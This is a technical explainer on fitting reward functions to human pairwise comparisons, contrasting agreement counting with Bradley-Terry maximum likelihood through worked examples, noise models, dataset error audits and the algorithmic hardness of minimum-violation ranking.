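# Counting agreements or modeling noise: two ways to fit a reward to human comparisons

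## Two ways to fit a reward to comparisons

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that turns people's choices into numbers. In its most common form, a person picks the better of two options, such as two answers from a chatbot or two short videos of a robot. A comparison is the pair of options with a label recording the pick. An analyst uses many comparisons to fit a reward function, a rule that gives every option a number called its reward, or score. Given two options, a person will probably prefer the one with the higher score.

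There are two main ways to fit a reward to comparisons. The first finds the reward that orders as many pairs as possible the way people did. The second assumes a model of how people choose, including how often they pick the option with the lower score, and finds the reward that makes the recorded labels most probable. People who train AI systems mostly use the second. The two methods often give the same ranking, but they can even rank different options first.

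### Why people compare, and what the reward is for

People use scales such as a score out of ten unevenly, although a score seems more direct than a comparison and would carry more information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and agents that play Atari video games on human judgments. They reported that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though this was an impression from running the study, not a measurement. In a related test, they removed human inconsistency by having a program supply the true total reward of each clip, then fitted one reward to those totals and another to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the true rewards varied so much. Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games.

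*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's (2026) textbook on training language models, gives another reason: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The label is therefore purely relative, and if both answers are wrong, the less wrong one is still preferred. Some projects let people mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers still commonly keep only which answer was preferred when they fit the reward.

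Sometimes people only want a ranking, as with chess players or competing products. In AI, the reward is also used in place of the person's judgment. Lambert describes the usual recipe for language models in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, fit a reward to people's comparisons of answers, then adjust the model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Robots can be trained in the same way. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and each comparison took three to five seconds on average. With 700 of these labels, their simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. With 900, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward.

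The people in that study judged less than one percent of what the learning system did, while the fitted reward scored all of it, so errors in the reward show up in the system's behavior. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some of the systems learning the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

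A reward function scores each option by itself, which is a real restriction. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, instead has a component that takes in two videos at once and predicts the label directly. Its developers measured how well the model ranked the robots' attempts, and the result rose from 0.325 with separate scores fitted in the standard way to 0.655 with this component. However, the component always needs a pair of videos to make a prediction.

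### The score gap and what each method charges for it

Both methods reduce each comparison to one number, the score gap, which is the reward of the preferred option minus the reward of the other. The gap is positive when the reward agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees.

The first method counts the comparisons with a positive score gap, and this number is called the agreement count. The 0-1 ranking loss is the share of comparisons that the reward orders wrongly, counting a gap of exactly zero as wrong. Minimizing this loss maximizes the agreement count.

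The second method needs a link function, a curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, list what such a curve must do. It has to rise with the difference, approach 0 and 1 at the extremes, and give the two options chances that add up to one. Plenty of curves qualify. By far the most popular is the logistic function, and the assumption that people choose according to it is the Bradley-Terry model:

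P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Treating the comparisons as independent, the likelihood of a whole set of labels is the product of their probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so analysts take the logarithm and work with a sum:

log-likelihood = −Σ ln(1 + exp(−score gap)), summed over all comparisons

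The maximum-likelihood fit is the set of scores that makes this sum as large as possible. Equivalently, it minimizes a total loss in which each comparison contributes ln(1 + exp(−score gap)). *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats Bradley-Terry as one of a family of methods that minimize a sum of penalties on the difference in rewards. Counting agreements has the same form, but its penalty is a step function instead of a smooth curve.

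| Score gap | 0-1 loss | Bradley-Terry probability of the label | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.007 | 5.01 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Plotted against the score gap, the 0-1 loss is 1 for negative gaps and drops to 0 when the gap reaches zero. The Bradley-Terry loss is almost a straight line for large negative gaps, falling by about one unit per unit of gap. It bends near a gap of zero, where the loss is 0.69, then flattens toward 0 without reaching it.

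So the two methods favor different changes to the scores. Raising the score gap for a badly contradicted label from −5 to −2 leaves the count of agreements unchanged but lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by 2.88. Raising a gap from −0.1 to 0.1 adds one agreement but lowers the loss by only 0.1. Doubling every score doesn't change the count, because the order stays the same, but it changes every Bradley-Terry probability that was not already one half. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the count nor the probabilities.

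### Where the methods come from

The probability models began in psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He treated the perceived quality of each sample as varying around a typical value along a normal curve, so he could estimate the distance between two samples from the proportion of judgments that favored one of them. In his simplest case, a 60 to 40 split puts them about 0.36 apart, measured in units of the spread of one sample's fluctuations. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the logistic version in a 1929 paper on rating chess players in tournaments where not everybody had met equally often. Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, explains that Zermelo used a probability model and maximum likelihood.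 David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, note that statisticians overlooked the paper until the mid-1960s. By then Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had rediscovered the model, in 1952, and it carries their names. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, add that Thurstone's curve and the logistic one usually give very similar fits. The counting methods come from voting and tournaments. John Kemeny's 1959 rule, as Muravyov (2013) describes it, picks the ordering with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the rankings people submitted. Patrick Slater's 1961 rule first takes the majority verdict on each pair and then, as Conitzer explains in *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates*, picks the ordering that contradicts the majority on the fewest pairs. *On the Minimum Violations Ranking of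 a Tournament* describes the same idea in sporting terms, where a violation is a case of one player ranking above another who beat them, and the best ranking has the fewest violations. Christiano and colleagues brought Bradley-Terry into the training of large neural networks in 2017, and Lambert treats it as the standard way to build a reward model.

### Three responses, thirty comparisons

The two methods can give different results even on a small example. Suppose a chatbot has written three responses, A, B and C, to the same question, and people compare each pair ten times. They prefer A to B by 6 to 4, A to C by 6 to 4, and B to C by 10 to 0. This could easily happen if B and C were the same answer except that C misspells a name, so that everyone prefers B to C, while A takes a different approach that six people in ten prefer to either.

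The counting method compares each of the six possible orderings of the three responses with the 30 labels. A, B, C agrees with 6 + 6 + 10 = 22 labels, and B, A, C agrees with 4 + 6 + 10 = 20. The other four orderings agree with 18, 12, 10 and 8. The method therefore chooses A, B, C, which has a 0-1 ranking loss of 8 in 30, or 27 percent. This ordering also matches the majority on every pair, so Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule would both give the same result.

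For Bradley-Terry, we can fix A's score at 0 because only differences between scores matter. The best scores for B and C make each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which is 12 for A, 14 for B and 4 for C. Solving those equations gives about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The resulting order is B, A, C, which agrees with only 20 of the 30 labels, for a loss of 33 percent. Because every pair was compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry order follows total wins, and B has two more than A.

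The fitted probabilities, multiplied by ten, can be set against the labels:

| Pair | Labels | Expected under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 6 | 4.24 |
| A preferred to C | 6 | 7.76 |
| B preferred to C | 10 | 8.24 |

The fitted wins add up to the observed totals (4.24 + 7.76 = 12 for A, 5.76 + 8.24 = 14 for B), yet each pair is off by 1.76 comparisons. No choice of scores could remove the mismatch, because in this model odds multiply along a chain. Hamilton and colleagues describe how I. J. Good used this property to derive the model in 1955. The odds of B against A are 4 to 6 in these data and the odds of A against C are 6 to 4, so the odds of B against C should be even, but people chose B ten times out of ten. The fit spreads this inconsistency over all three pairs and ranks B above A, even though people chose A over B six times out of ten.

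Bradley-Terry puts B first because of the ten comparisons between B and C, which don't involve A. If B had beaten C by only 8 to 2, A and B would have had 12 wins each and equal scores. At 7 to 3, A would have come first. When we count agreements instead, the two leading orderings both match all ten labels favoring B over C, so the choice between them depends only on the comparisons between A and B, which A won 6 to 4.

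The Bradley-Terry result is also close. The log-likelihood is −16.79 at the best scores and −16.94 when A and B are held equal and C is refitted, so the labels are about 1.16 times as probable with B ahead as with the two tied. Moving B ahead lowers the log-likelihood of the labels on the A and B pair by 0.42 and raises it by 0.57 on the two pairs that involve C.

Whether A or B should rank higher depends partly on what the ranking is for. Someone who must show users one of the two, and whose users resemble the labelers, has a reason to show A. But B won 14 of its 20 comparisons and A won 12, which is a reason to pick B when the goal is to find the response that does best against the others in the set.

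All of that assumes the labels are correct. If one of the six people who chose A over B meant to choose B, the corrected split is 5 to 5 and the two leading orderings tie at 21 agreements. If instead one of the four who chose B meant to choose A, A and B have 13 wins each and Bradley-Terry ties them. One wrong label can turn either method's answer into a tie, so this example can't show which method is more robust to wrong labels. That depends on how many labels are wrong and which pairs they affect.

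For a new comparison of A with B, counting predicts that A will win, while Bradley-Terry gives A a 42 percent chance. If people really do prefer A six times in ten, counting predicts better, and B's easy wins over C have skewed the Bradley-Terry estimate. But ten labels is a small sample. A fair coin lands heads six or more times in ten tosses 38 percent of the time, and if A's lead over B is luck, the evidence from the other two pairs may improve the prediction.

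## What kind of errors each method assumes

Some wrong labels come from close calls, where the labeler could have gone either way. Others are slips that can happen on any pair, such as clicking the wrong button. Under Bradley-Terry, most wrong labels come from close calls. Counting agreements is also a maximum-likelihood fit, but under a model in which every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled.

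### Counting as a maximum-likelihood fit

Suppose the options have a correct order, and every label has the same chance q, called the flip rate, of going against it, however far apart the two options are. Suppose also that flips are independent and q is below one half.

Now take any candidate order. Out of m comparisons it contradicts some number v, which are its violations. If the candidate were correct, each violation would have had probability q and each of the other m − v labels probability 1 − q. Multiplying these together gives

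likelihood = q^v × (1 − q)^(m − v)

Taking logarithms and collecting the terms that contain v gives

log-likelihood = m ln(1 − q) − v ln((1 − q)/q)

The first term is the same for every candidate. In the second, ln((1 − q)/q) is positive because q is below one half, so each extra violation lowers the log-likelihood by the same amount. The order with the fewest violations, called the minimum violations ranking, therefore has the highest likelihood. Jerdee and Newman derive this result as a special case of a broader model. The result also holds for a reward function fitted to comparisons, where a violation is a comparison with a negative score gap.

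The best order can be found without knowing the flip rate q, since every value below one half gives the same winner. The flip rate only affects how strongly the labels favor that winner. At a flip rate of 10 percent, each extra violation makes the labels 9 times less probable, and at 40 percent only 1.5 times. The maximum-likelihood estimate of q is v/m, which is the 0-1 ranking loss of the winning order. For the three responses in the earlier example, this is 8 in 30, or 27 percent. At that rate the runner-up, B, A, C, has two more violations and makes the labels 7.6 times less probable than A, B, C does.

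The two methods agree only if the order has no ties and every labeler has the same flip rate. Jerdee and Newman give a tied pair an even chance either way, while the 0-1 ranking loss counts a tie as an error. A plain count also treats all labelers as equally reliable. If one person gets 10 percent of labels wrong and another 40 percent, the same algebra gives a weighted count, in which contradicting the first person adds 2.20 and contradicting the second adds 0.41.

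### Luck and depth

Jerdee and Newman's broader model has two extra parameters, which they call luck (α) and depth (β):

P(i preferred to j) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−β(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The formula can be read as a mixture in which a coin toss decides a share α of the comparisons and a Bradley-Terry choice decides the rest. The coin toss picks the worse option half the time, so even when one option is vastly better, a share α/2 of the labels are still wrong. Depth controls how steeply the curve rises as the difference between the scores grows.

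With α = 0 and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If α stays above zero while β grows without limit, the curve becomes a step and every pair has the same flip rate, α/2. The best fit is then the same as the one found by counting agreements. The table gives the chance that a label contradicts the scores in three cases.

| Difference in scores | Bradley-Terry (α = 0, β = 1) | Constant flips (α = 0.4, β infinite) | Some of each (α = 0.2, β = 1) |
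|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 20% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 20% | 11% |

Under Bradley-Terry, labelers are almost guessing on the closest pairs and almost never wrong on the most lopsided ones. If labels instead flip at a constant rate, labelers are as likely to misjudge an obvious pair as a subtle one. Neither assumption seems quite right for people reading chatbot answers, who are presumably unsure about close pairs and also sometimes stop paying attention, and the method in the last column allows for both kinds of error.

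Depth is meaningful only once the scale of the scores is fixed, because doubling β and halving every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) expresses the same quantity as a noise level that divides the difference in scores, and treats it as known. Jerdee and Newman instead put a bell-shaped prior on the scores, so that two typical competitors are about one unit apart. A depth of 1 then means the better of two such competitors wins 73 percent of the contests that luck doesn't decide.

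The model was fitted to 15 datasets. Among the games and sports, the estimated depth ranged from 0.68 for Scrabble to 1.77 for a video game, and there was little evidence of luck. Social hierarchies were deeper, from 3.54 for friendship nominations among high-school students to about 100 for captive hyenas, and many clearly involved some luck. At the hyenas' depth, fitting the model is practically the same as counting violations. None of the datasets consisted of people judging AI outputs, so these results don't show how much depth or luck to expect in such judgments.

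### When counting finds the right order anyway

A constant flip rate is enough to justify counting, but counting can find the right order under a much weaker condition. The better option in each pair only has to win with a probability p above one half, and p can differ from pair to pair. Psychologists call this condition weak stochastic transitivity. On average, an order that ranks a pair correctly contradicts a share 1 − p of its labels, while an order that ranks it incorrectly contradicts the larger share p. The true order therefore has the fewest expected violations on every pair. With enough labels on every pair, the observed counts will be close to the expected ones, and counting will find the true order. A similar condition underlies Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, a counting method from econometrics.

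The reward function must also be able to produce the true order. If it can only use the length of an answer, and some short answers are better than some long ones, it will misorder some pairs whatever its settings. Misordering a pair with n labels adds n(2p − 1) expected violations, so the counting method will first misorder pairs that are close or have few labels. The fitted reward then depends on which pairs the analyst collected.

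The two methods can rank the three responses differently even with plenty of data. Suppose people really do prefer A to B and A to C 60 percent of the time, and always prefer B to C. As labels accumulate, counting settles on the order A, B, C. If each pair gets the same number of labels, Bradley-Terry keeps B first no matter how many arrive, because it ranks responses by total wins and B has the most.

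This weak condition is enough to rank the options, but Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, show that under it no method can guarantee much better estimates of the choice probabilities than with no assumptions at all. They get good estimates by assuming strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A ranks above B, A beats every third option at least as often as B does. Every model with a link function, including Bradley-Terry, satisfies this stronger condition, but so do many patterns of choice that no link function can produce.

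Shah and colleagues explain one such pattern with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter, and whose comfort falls in the same order. Buyers usually compare comfort, with some noise, but when fuel economy differs by 10 or more they always take the more economical car. They choose car 1 over car 2 in 75 percent of cases and car 3 over car 4 in 62.5 percent. With a link function, the score gap between cars 1 and 2 must then be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4, so car 1 should beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in 87.5 percent of cases, and car 2 beats car 4 every time. One score per car can't express this pattern, because how often people go against the overall order depends on what differs between the cars.

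The same paper cites experiments from 1959 to 1997 in which models of this kind fitted people's choices poorly. The most recent experiment rejected every link function tested, while strong stochastic transitivity usually held. So there are good reasons to test Bradley-Terry before relying on it.

### Checking what errors a dataset contains

The most direct check is to show some pairs to the same person twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a sensible design, although its participants rated how similar two responses were instead of choosing the one they preferred. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, and also saw a few pairs of identical responses as an attention test. Reversing the order matters for preferences too, because someone who always picks the response on the left will contradict themselves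 on every repeat.

If both labels have the same flip rate q and the errors are independent, the two labels disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The disagreement rate d is then 2q(1 − q), and solving for q gives

q = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

A disagreement rate of 18 percent means a flip rate of 10 percent. If half of the repeats disagree, the labels are random. But repeats don't reveal mistakes that a person makes the same way both times. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

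The next check is to fit a reward on part of the data, group the remaining comparisons by the difference between the two scores, and plot the share of labels in each group that disagree with the reward. Under Bradley-Terry, this share starts near 50 percent and falls toward zero as the difference grows, while under constant flips it stays flat. If it falls and then levels off above zero, the labels contain both kinds of error, and the level where it flattens estimates α/2. Badly estimated scores can produce a similar floor, because some pairs that look far apart are really close, so the plot is more reliable when each option appears in many comparisons.

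Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, made this kind of plot for labels from an AI model. They had GPT-4o label two sets of comparisons, trained a reward on its labels, sorted the comparisons by score gap and checked the labels against human ones. GPT-4o matched the human labels 74.7 percent of the time on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, and 78.8 percent on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Its labels were mostly right where the score gap was large and positive, and became less accurate as the gap shrank. Where the gap was strongly negative, the labels were wrong so often that the researchers reversed them. This pattern is closer to Bradley-Terry than to constant flips, but the reward was trained on the same labels it was used to check, so some of the pattern is automatic.

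Fitting luck (α) and depth (β) quantifies what the plot shows. Jerdee and Newman give both parameters broad priors, then draw a few thousand posterior samples of luck, depth and scores to see how widely the values vary. An α close to zero favors Bradley-Terry, while a large β with α clearly above zero favors counting. Luck and depth are hard to separate when most pairs are close, because more luck and less depth both push the probabilities toward one half. It helps to include some pairs in which one answer is obviously better, since Bradley-Terry predicts almost no errors there.

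The final check compares Bradley-Terry with a model that fits a separate win probability to each pair. The second model always fits at least as well, so the check tests whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. The usual statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. If Bradley-Terry is correct and there are many labels, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of pairs compared minus the number of scores fitted. *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) describes the Bradley-Terry model in this comparison, with a binomial count of wins for each pair and n − 1 free scores for n options.

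Many AI datasets can't support this test, which needs several labels per pair and pairs that form closed loops, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes an audit of HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from Nvidia. Of 22,756 prompts, 22,112 had only one pair of responses, and just one had a loop. Without loops, a separate score for each response can reproduce any set of win rates, so Bradley-Terry can't fail the test. A reward function shared across prompts could still fit badly, but the cause might be the function rather than Bradley-Terry.

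### The test on three responses

The three responses from the earlier example do form a loop, with ten labels on each pair. These are the best fits under each assumption:

| Assumption | A over B | A over C | B over C | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flips, order A, B, C | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | −17.40 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.82 | −16.79 |
| Free probabilities | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −13.46 |

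The first figure is 8 ln(8/30) + 22 ln(22/30). The last adds 6 ln 0.6 + 4 ln 0.4 for each of the two pairs that involve A. The third pair adds zero because its ten labels all get probability 1.

The labels are 1.8 times as probable under Bradley-Terry as under constant flips, which is almost no evidence for preferring Bradley-Terry. If A and B are allowed to tie, the log-likelihood under constant flips rises to −16.94 and the difference shrinks further.

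The free model fits better than either. The statistic against Bradley-Terry is 2 × (16.79 − 13.46) = 6.65, with one degree of freedom because there are three pairs and two free scores. The chi-squared table gives a probability of 1.0 percent, which looks like a clear rejection of Bradley-Terry.

But the chi-squared approximation is unreliable with so few labels. Pearson's version of the test, which should agree with it in large samples, gives 2.3 percent. An exact calculation is possible because, under Bradley-Terry, the win totals contain all the information the labels hold about the scores. Only five sets of results give A 12 wins, B 14 and C 4, because A must beat B between two and six times, and the totals then determine the results for the other two pairs. Given those totals, the actual result has a probability of 4.8 percent, and only one of the other four is less likely, at 1.0 percent.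 The exact probability of a result at least this unusual is therefore 5.8 percent. A similar exact test of constant flips, taking the order A, B, C as given, gives 7.5 percent. With 30 labels, both models look doubtful, but neither can be ruled out. With 300 labels in the same proportions, the statistic would be 66.5 and Bradley-Terry would clearly be wrong.

The free model's certainty that B beats C is no more trustworthy, because a response that wins three times in four will still win all ten comparisons in about one set of ten out of 18. Bradley-Terry can produce the same kind of false certainty. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that, with some sets of results, its estimated probabilities are also exactly 0 or 1.

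### Error rates in public preference data

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels run from about 1 percent to 60 percent, largely because researchers measure different things.

The widest comparison is in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which ran Cleanlab, software that flags labels a trained model rates as unlikely, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 percent of HelpSteer, 6.1 percent of UltraFeedback, 39 percent of HH-RLHF and 48 percent of SHP. The two highest figures are probably too high. If random flips had reversed 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, no judge could be expected to match more than 61 percent of them, yet GPT-4o matched 74.7 percent in Xu and colleagues' test. This assumes that both groups used similar versions of the data. Pan and colleagues also train their models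 to rate each response by itself, so the check may flag a label as an error when a mediocre answer won because its rival was worse. They argue that error rates vary from one example to the next, which is plausible, but a single percentage per dataset can't show it.

Human labels can be checked more reliably in robot simulations, because the true reward is known. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares the two for two sets of clips of a simulated hand handling a pen. The labels contradicted the true reward in 60 percent of one set and 55 percent of the other. The paper treats this as noise, but pure guessing would give 50 percent. Unless the excess is due to chance, people were probably judging something other than what the reward measures. Both methods would then learn a reward that tends to rank clips in the wrong order, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't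 help.

Most datasets report only how often different people agree, which doesn't separate mistakes from real differences of taste. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39.2 percent of items, exactly two agreed on 52.5 percent, and all three differed on 8.3 percent. Two people picked at random would therefore agree about 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if everyone guessed.

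Agreement figures also depend on which ratings the developers removed. A common measure is weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for its 40,476 comparisons. Its predecessor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), reports 0.706 for helpfulness ratings, but its developers collected up to five ratings of each response and kept only the three that agreed best. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used all three to five annotators per pair in HelpSteer2 and found a kappa of 0.389 for the preferences implied by their ratings. It found 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. The two HelpSteer2 figures measure slightly different things, but dropping the least consistent ratings probably explains much of the difference.

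Repeat labels are rarer but come closer to measuring error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, and one of the answers drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The formula for repeats gives a flip rate of 20 percent. This is a slight overestimate, because switching to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent. It is also rough, since sampling error alone allows an agreement rate from about 57 to 78 percent.

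That study also gives some evidence on whether errors depend on the pair. People chose the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 when they had called it "slightly better". These results correspond to flip rates of about 15 and 29 percent. Bradley-Terry predicts more errors on close pairs, but a 15 percent rate on strong preferences looks more like error that doesn't depend on the pair. A difference this large between the two rates would arise by chance about one time in six.

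The HelpSteer3 audit has far more labels and shows a much sharper pattern. For each pair, it held out one person's judgment and checked it against the others, using only cases in which the others all agreed on the better response. Where the others had only a weak preference, the held-out person agreed 96.35 percent of the time. Where their preference was moderate or strong, the held-out person agreed in all 3,929 cases. This looks like Bradley-Terry's pattern, with all the errors on close pairs and no floor on the error rate, but perfect agreement across so many cases is suspicious. HelpSteer2 had discarded samples on which annotators were too far apart, and if HelpSteer3 was filtered similarly, strong preferences with a dissenter would have been removed before the audit.

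Errors can also depend on the subject and lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied scores out of 100 instead of comparisons, and looked at pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. The scores were at least 15 points apart in 19.9 percent of these pairs in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, and in 35.7 percent in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Constant flips and Bradley-Terry both assume that an error in favor of one option is exactly as likely as the same error in favor of the other, so neither method's assumptions hold if comparisons contain errors like these.

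## Fitting by counting agreements

The agreement count is easy to calculate for any one reward, but finding the reward with the highest count can take an enormous search. In a fixed list of items, such as 20 chess players, each item has its own score, so the search is over possible rankings. A reward that must score new options, such as chatbot answers or robot paths, has to calculate each score from the option's features, so the search is over the weights on those features.

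### Ranking a fixed list

The comparisons form a graph in which each item is a point and each label is an arrow from the preferred item to the other one. If the arrows form no cycle, some order agrees with every label. If there is a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, every order contradicts at least one of its arrows. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, and the smallest such set is the minimum feedback arc set.

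The size of the minimum feedback arc set is also the smallest number of violations any order can have. In a given order, the violations are the arrows that point up the list. Removing them leaves only arrows that point down, which can't form a cycle, so the violations are a feedback arc set. Conversely, once we remove a feedback arc set, we can list the items so that every remaining arrow points down, and this order contradicts at most the arrows we removed. If several people label the same pair, each label gets its own arrow. For the three responses in the earlier example, the minimum set has eight arrows, one for each of the four labels that put B over A and the four that put C over A.

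Trying every order is impractical beyond short lists, since 20 items have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Better methods exist, but none is known to be fast on every input, because the problem is NP-hard. This means that a method that always solved it in time growing as a fixed power of the number of items would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The classic proof turns one of those other problems into a ranking problem. Suppose a city wants to put guards on as few junctions as possible, with a guard on at least one end of every street. Each junction becomes two items, an entrance and an exit, with an arrow from the entrance to the exit. Each street becomes two arrows, one from each junction's exit to the other junction's entrance. Every street then creates a cycle through both its junctions. Removing a junction's own arrow breaks every cycle through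 that junction. Removing a street arrow never does better, because any cycle that uses it must continue through the next junction's own arrow. So the fewest arrows that must be removed to break every cycle equals the fewest guards, and a fast ranking method would also solve the guard problem quickly, which is NP-hard.

*Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) explains that the problem stays NP-hard even when every pair has exactly one label, a case known as a tournament. Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even with only four voters, according to *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament* (2010). *Learning to Order Things* (2011) proves that combining several people's rankings is hard even if each person only sorts the items into three levels. With two levels, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, it becomes easy. Each person's preference between two items is the difference between their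 votes on those items, so sorting by total votes gives the best order.

### Approximations and exact methods

For tournaments, a variant of quicksort ranks the items by picking one at random, putting everything that beat it above and everything that lost to it below, then repeating this within each group. Mohammadshirazi and Bagheri (2019), in *Apply Sorting Algorithms to FAST Problem*, cite a proof by Ailon, Charikar and Newman that the resulting ranking has, on average, at most three times the minimum number of violations. A more complicated method by Mathieu and Schudy can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum in polynomial time, but its running time rises extremely fast as the percentage shrinks.

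Most preference datasets have labels for only a small share of the possible pairs, and the guarantees for such data are weaker. The best known guarantee is a multiple of the minimum that grows with the number of items n, roughly as log n × log log n. Mohammadshirazi and Bagheri also cite a proof that no fast method can guarantee less than 1.36 times the minimum on such data, unless all these hard problems can be solved quickly.

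When labels are noisy, guaranteeing an error within a small multiple of the minimum may be of little use. If the best order contradicts 20 percent of the labels, a guarantee of three times the minimum allows an order that contradicts 60 percent, while a random order contradicts 50 percent on average.

Exact methods work best when the labels are nearly consistent. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament* gives an exact algorithm for Kemeny's rule, with a running time that is exponential only in the square root of the minimum number of violations. Song and colleagues give an exact method for tournaments that contain none of four small patterns. The bound on its running time grows as n⁹, which is 10¹⁸ for 100 items, so the method is mostly of theoretical interest.

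### Why random errors make the problem easier

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and labels with human mistakes may be much easier to fit. *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies a tournament with a true order, where each label is independently correct with probability at least ½ + γ, for some fixed γ above zero. A constant flip rate is the simplest case. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that, with high probability, returns an order with the fewest violations.

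Counting agreements works because the order that agrees with the most labels is almost certainly close to the true one. Suppose the flip rate is 20 percent, so γ is 0.3. An order that differs from the truth on 100 pairs can agree with at least as many labels as the true order only if at least 50 of those 100 labels are wrong. The chance of that is at most exp(−2 × 100 × 0.3²), or about one in 65 million. There are many such orders, but as the distance from the truth grows, the chance for each order eventually shrinks faster than the number of orders grows. Braverman and Mossel show that the total distance items move from their true places is at most proportional to n, and that no item moves by more than a constant multiple of log n.

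The algorithm therefore adds items one at a time and only has to rearrange them locally. If every item is within k places of its best position, the search takes about n² × 2^(6k) steps. Because k grows like log n, the factor 2^(6k) is a fixed power of n, so the running time is polynomial.

The running time is polynomial but can still be impractical. When k is 10, the factor 2^(6k) is about 10¹⁸. The bound on the exponent of n also grows as 1/γ⁴, so halving γ, the labelers' edge over guessing, multiplies that bound by 16. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) reduces this growth to roughly 1/γ³ and extends the method to labels of different strengths. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) gives up a little accuracy for a much faster algorithm. It takes about n² log log n steps and needs only a constant multiple of n log n comparisons.

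Ranking items by their number of wins is simpler still. Braverman and Mossel point out that this produces roughly n^1.5 more violations than the optimal ranking. That is small next to the number of pairs: for 10,000 items, it is about a million out of 50 million. This is consistent with *Inference of rankings planted in random tournaments* (2024), which proves that ranking by wins gets almost the maximum possible agreement if γ is much larger than 1/√n. Someone who wants a good order could start with the ranking by wins and then try swapping nearby items.

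These results hold only if the error rate stays clearly below one half on every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, two items with nearly equal scores violate this condition. Even when it holds, the order that agrees with the most labels isn't exactly the true one, because only one noisy label directly compares each pair of neighbors.

### Fitting weights with a mixed-integer program

The usual way to score options that aren't in the comparisons is to describe each option by a list of features and give each feature a weight. The reward is the weighted sum of the features. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the features of the preferred option minus those of the other. The score gap is then w·dᵢ, where w is the list of weights.

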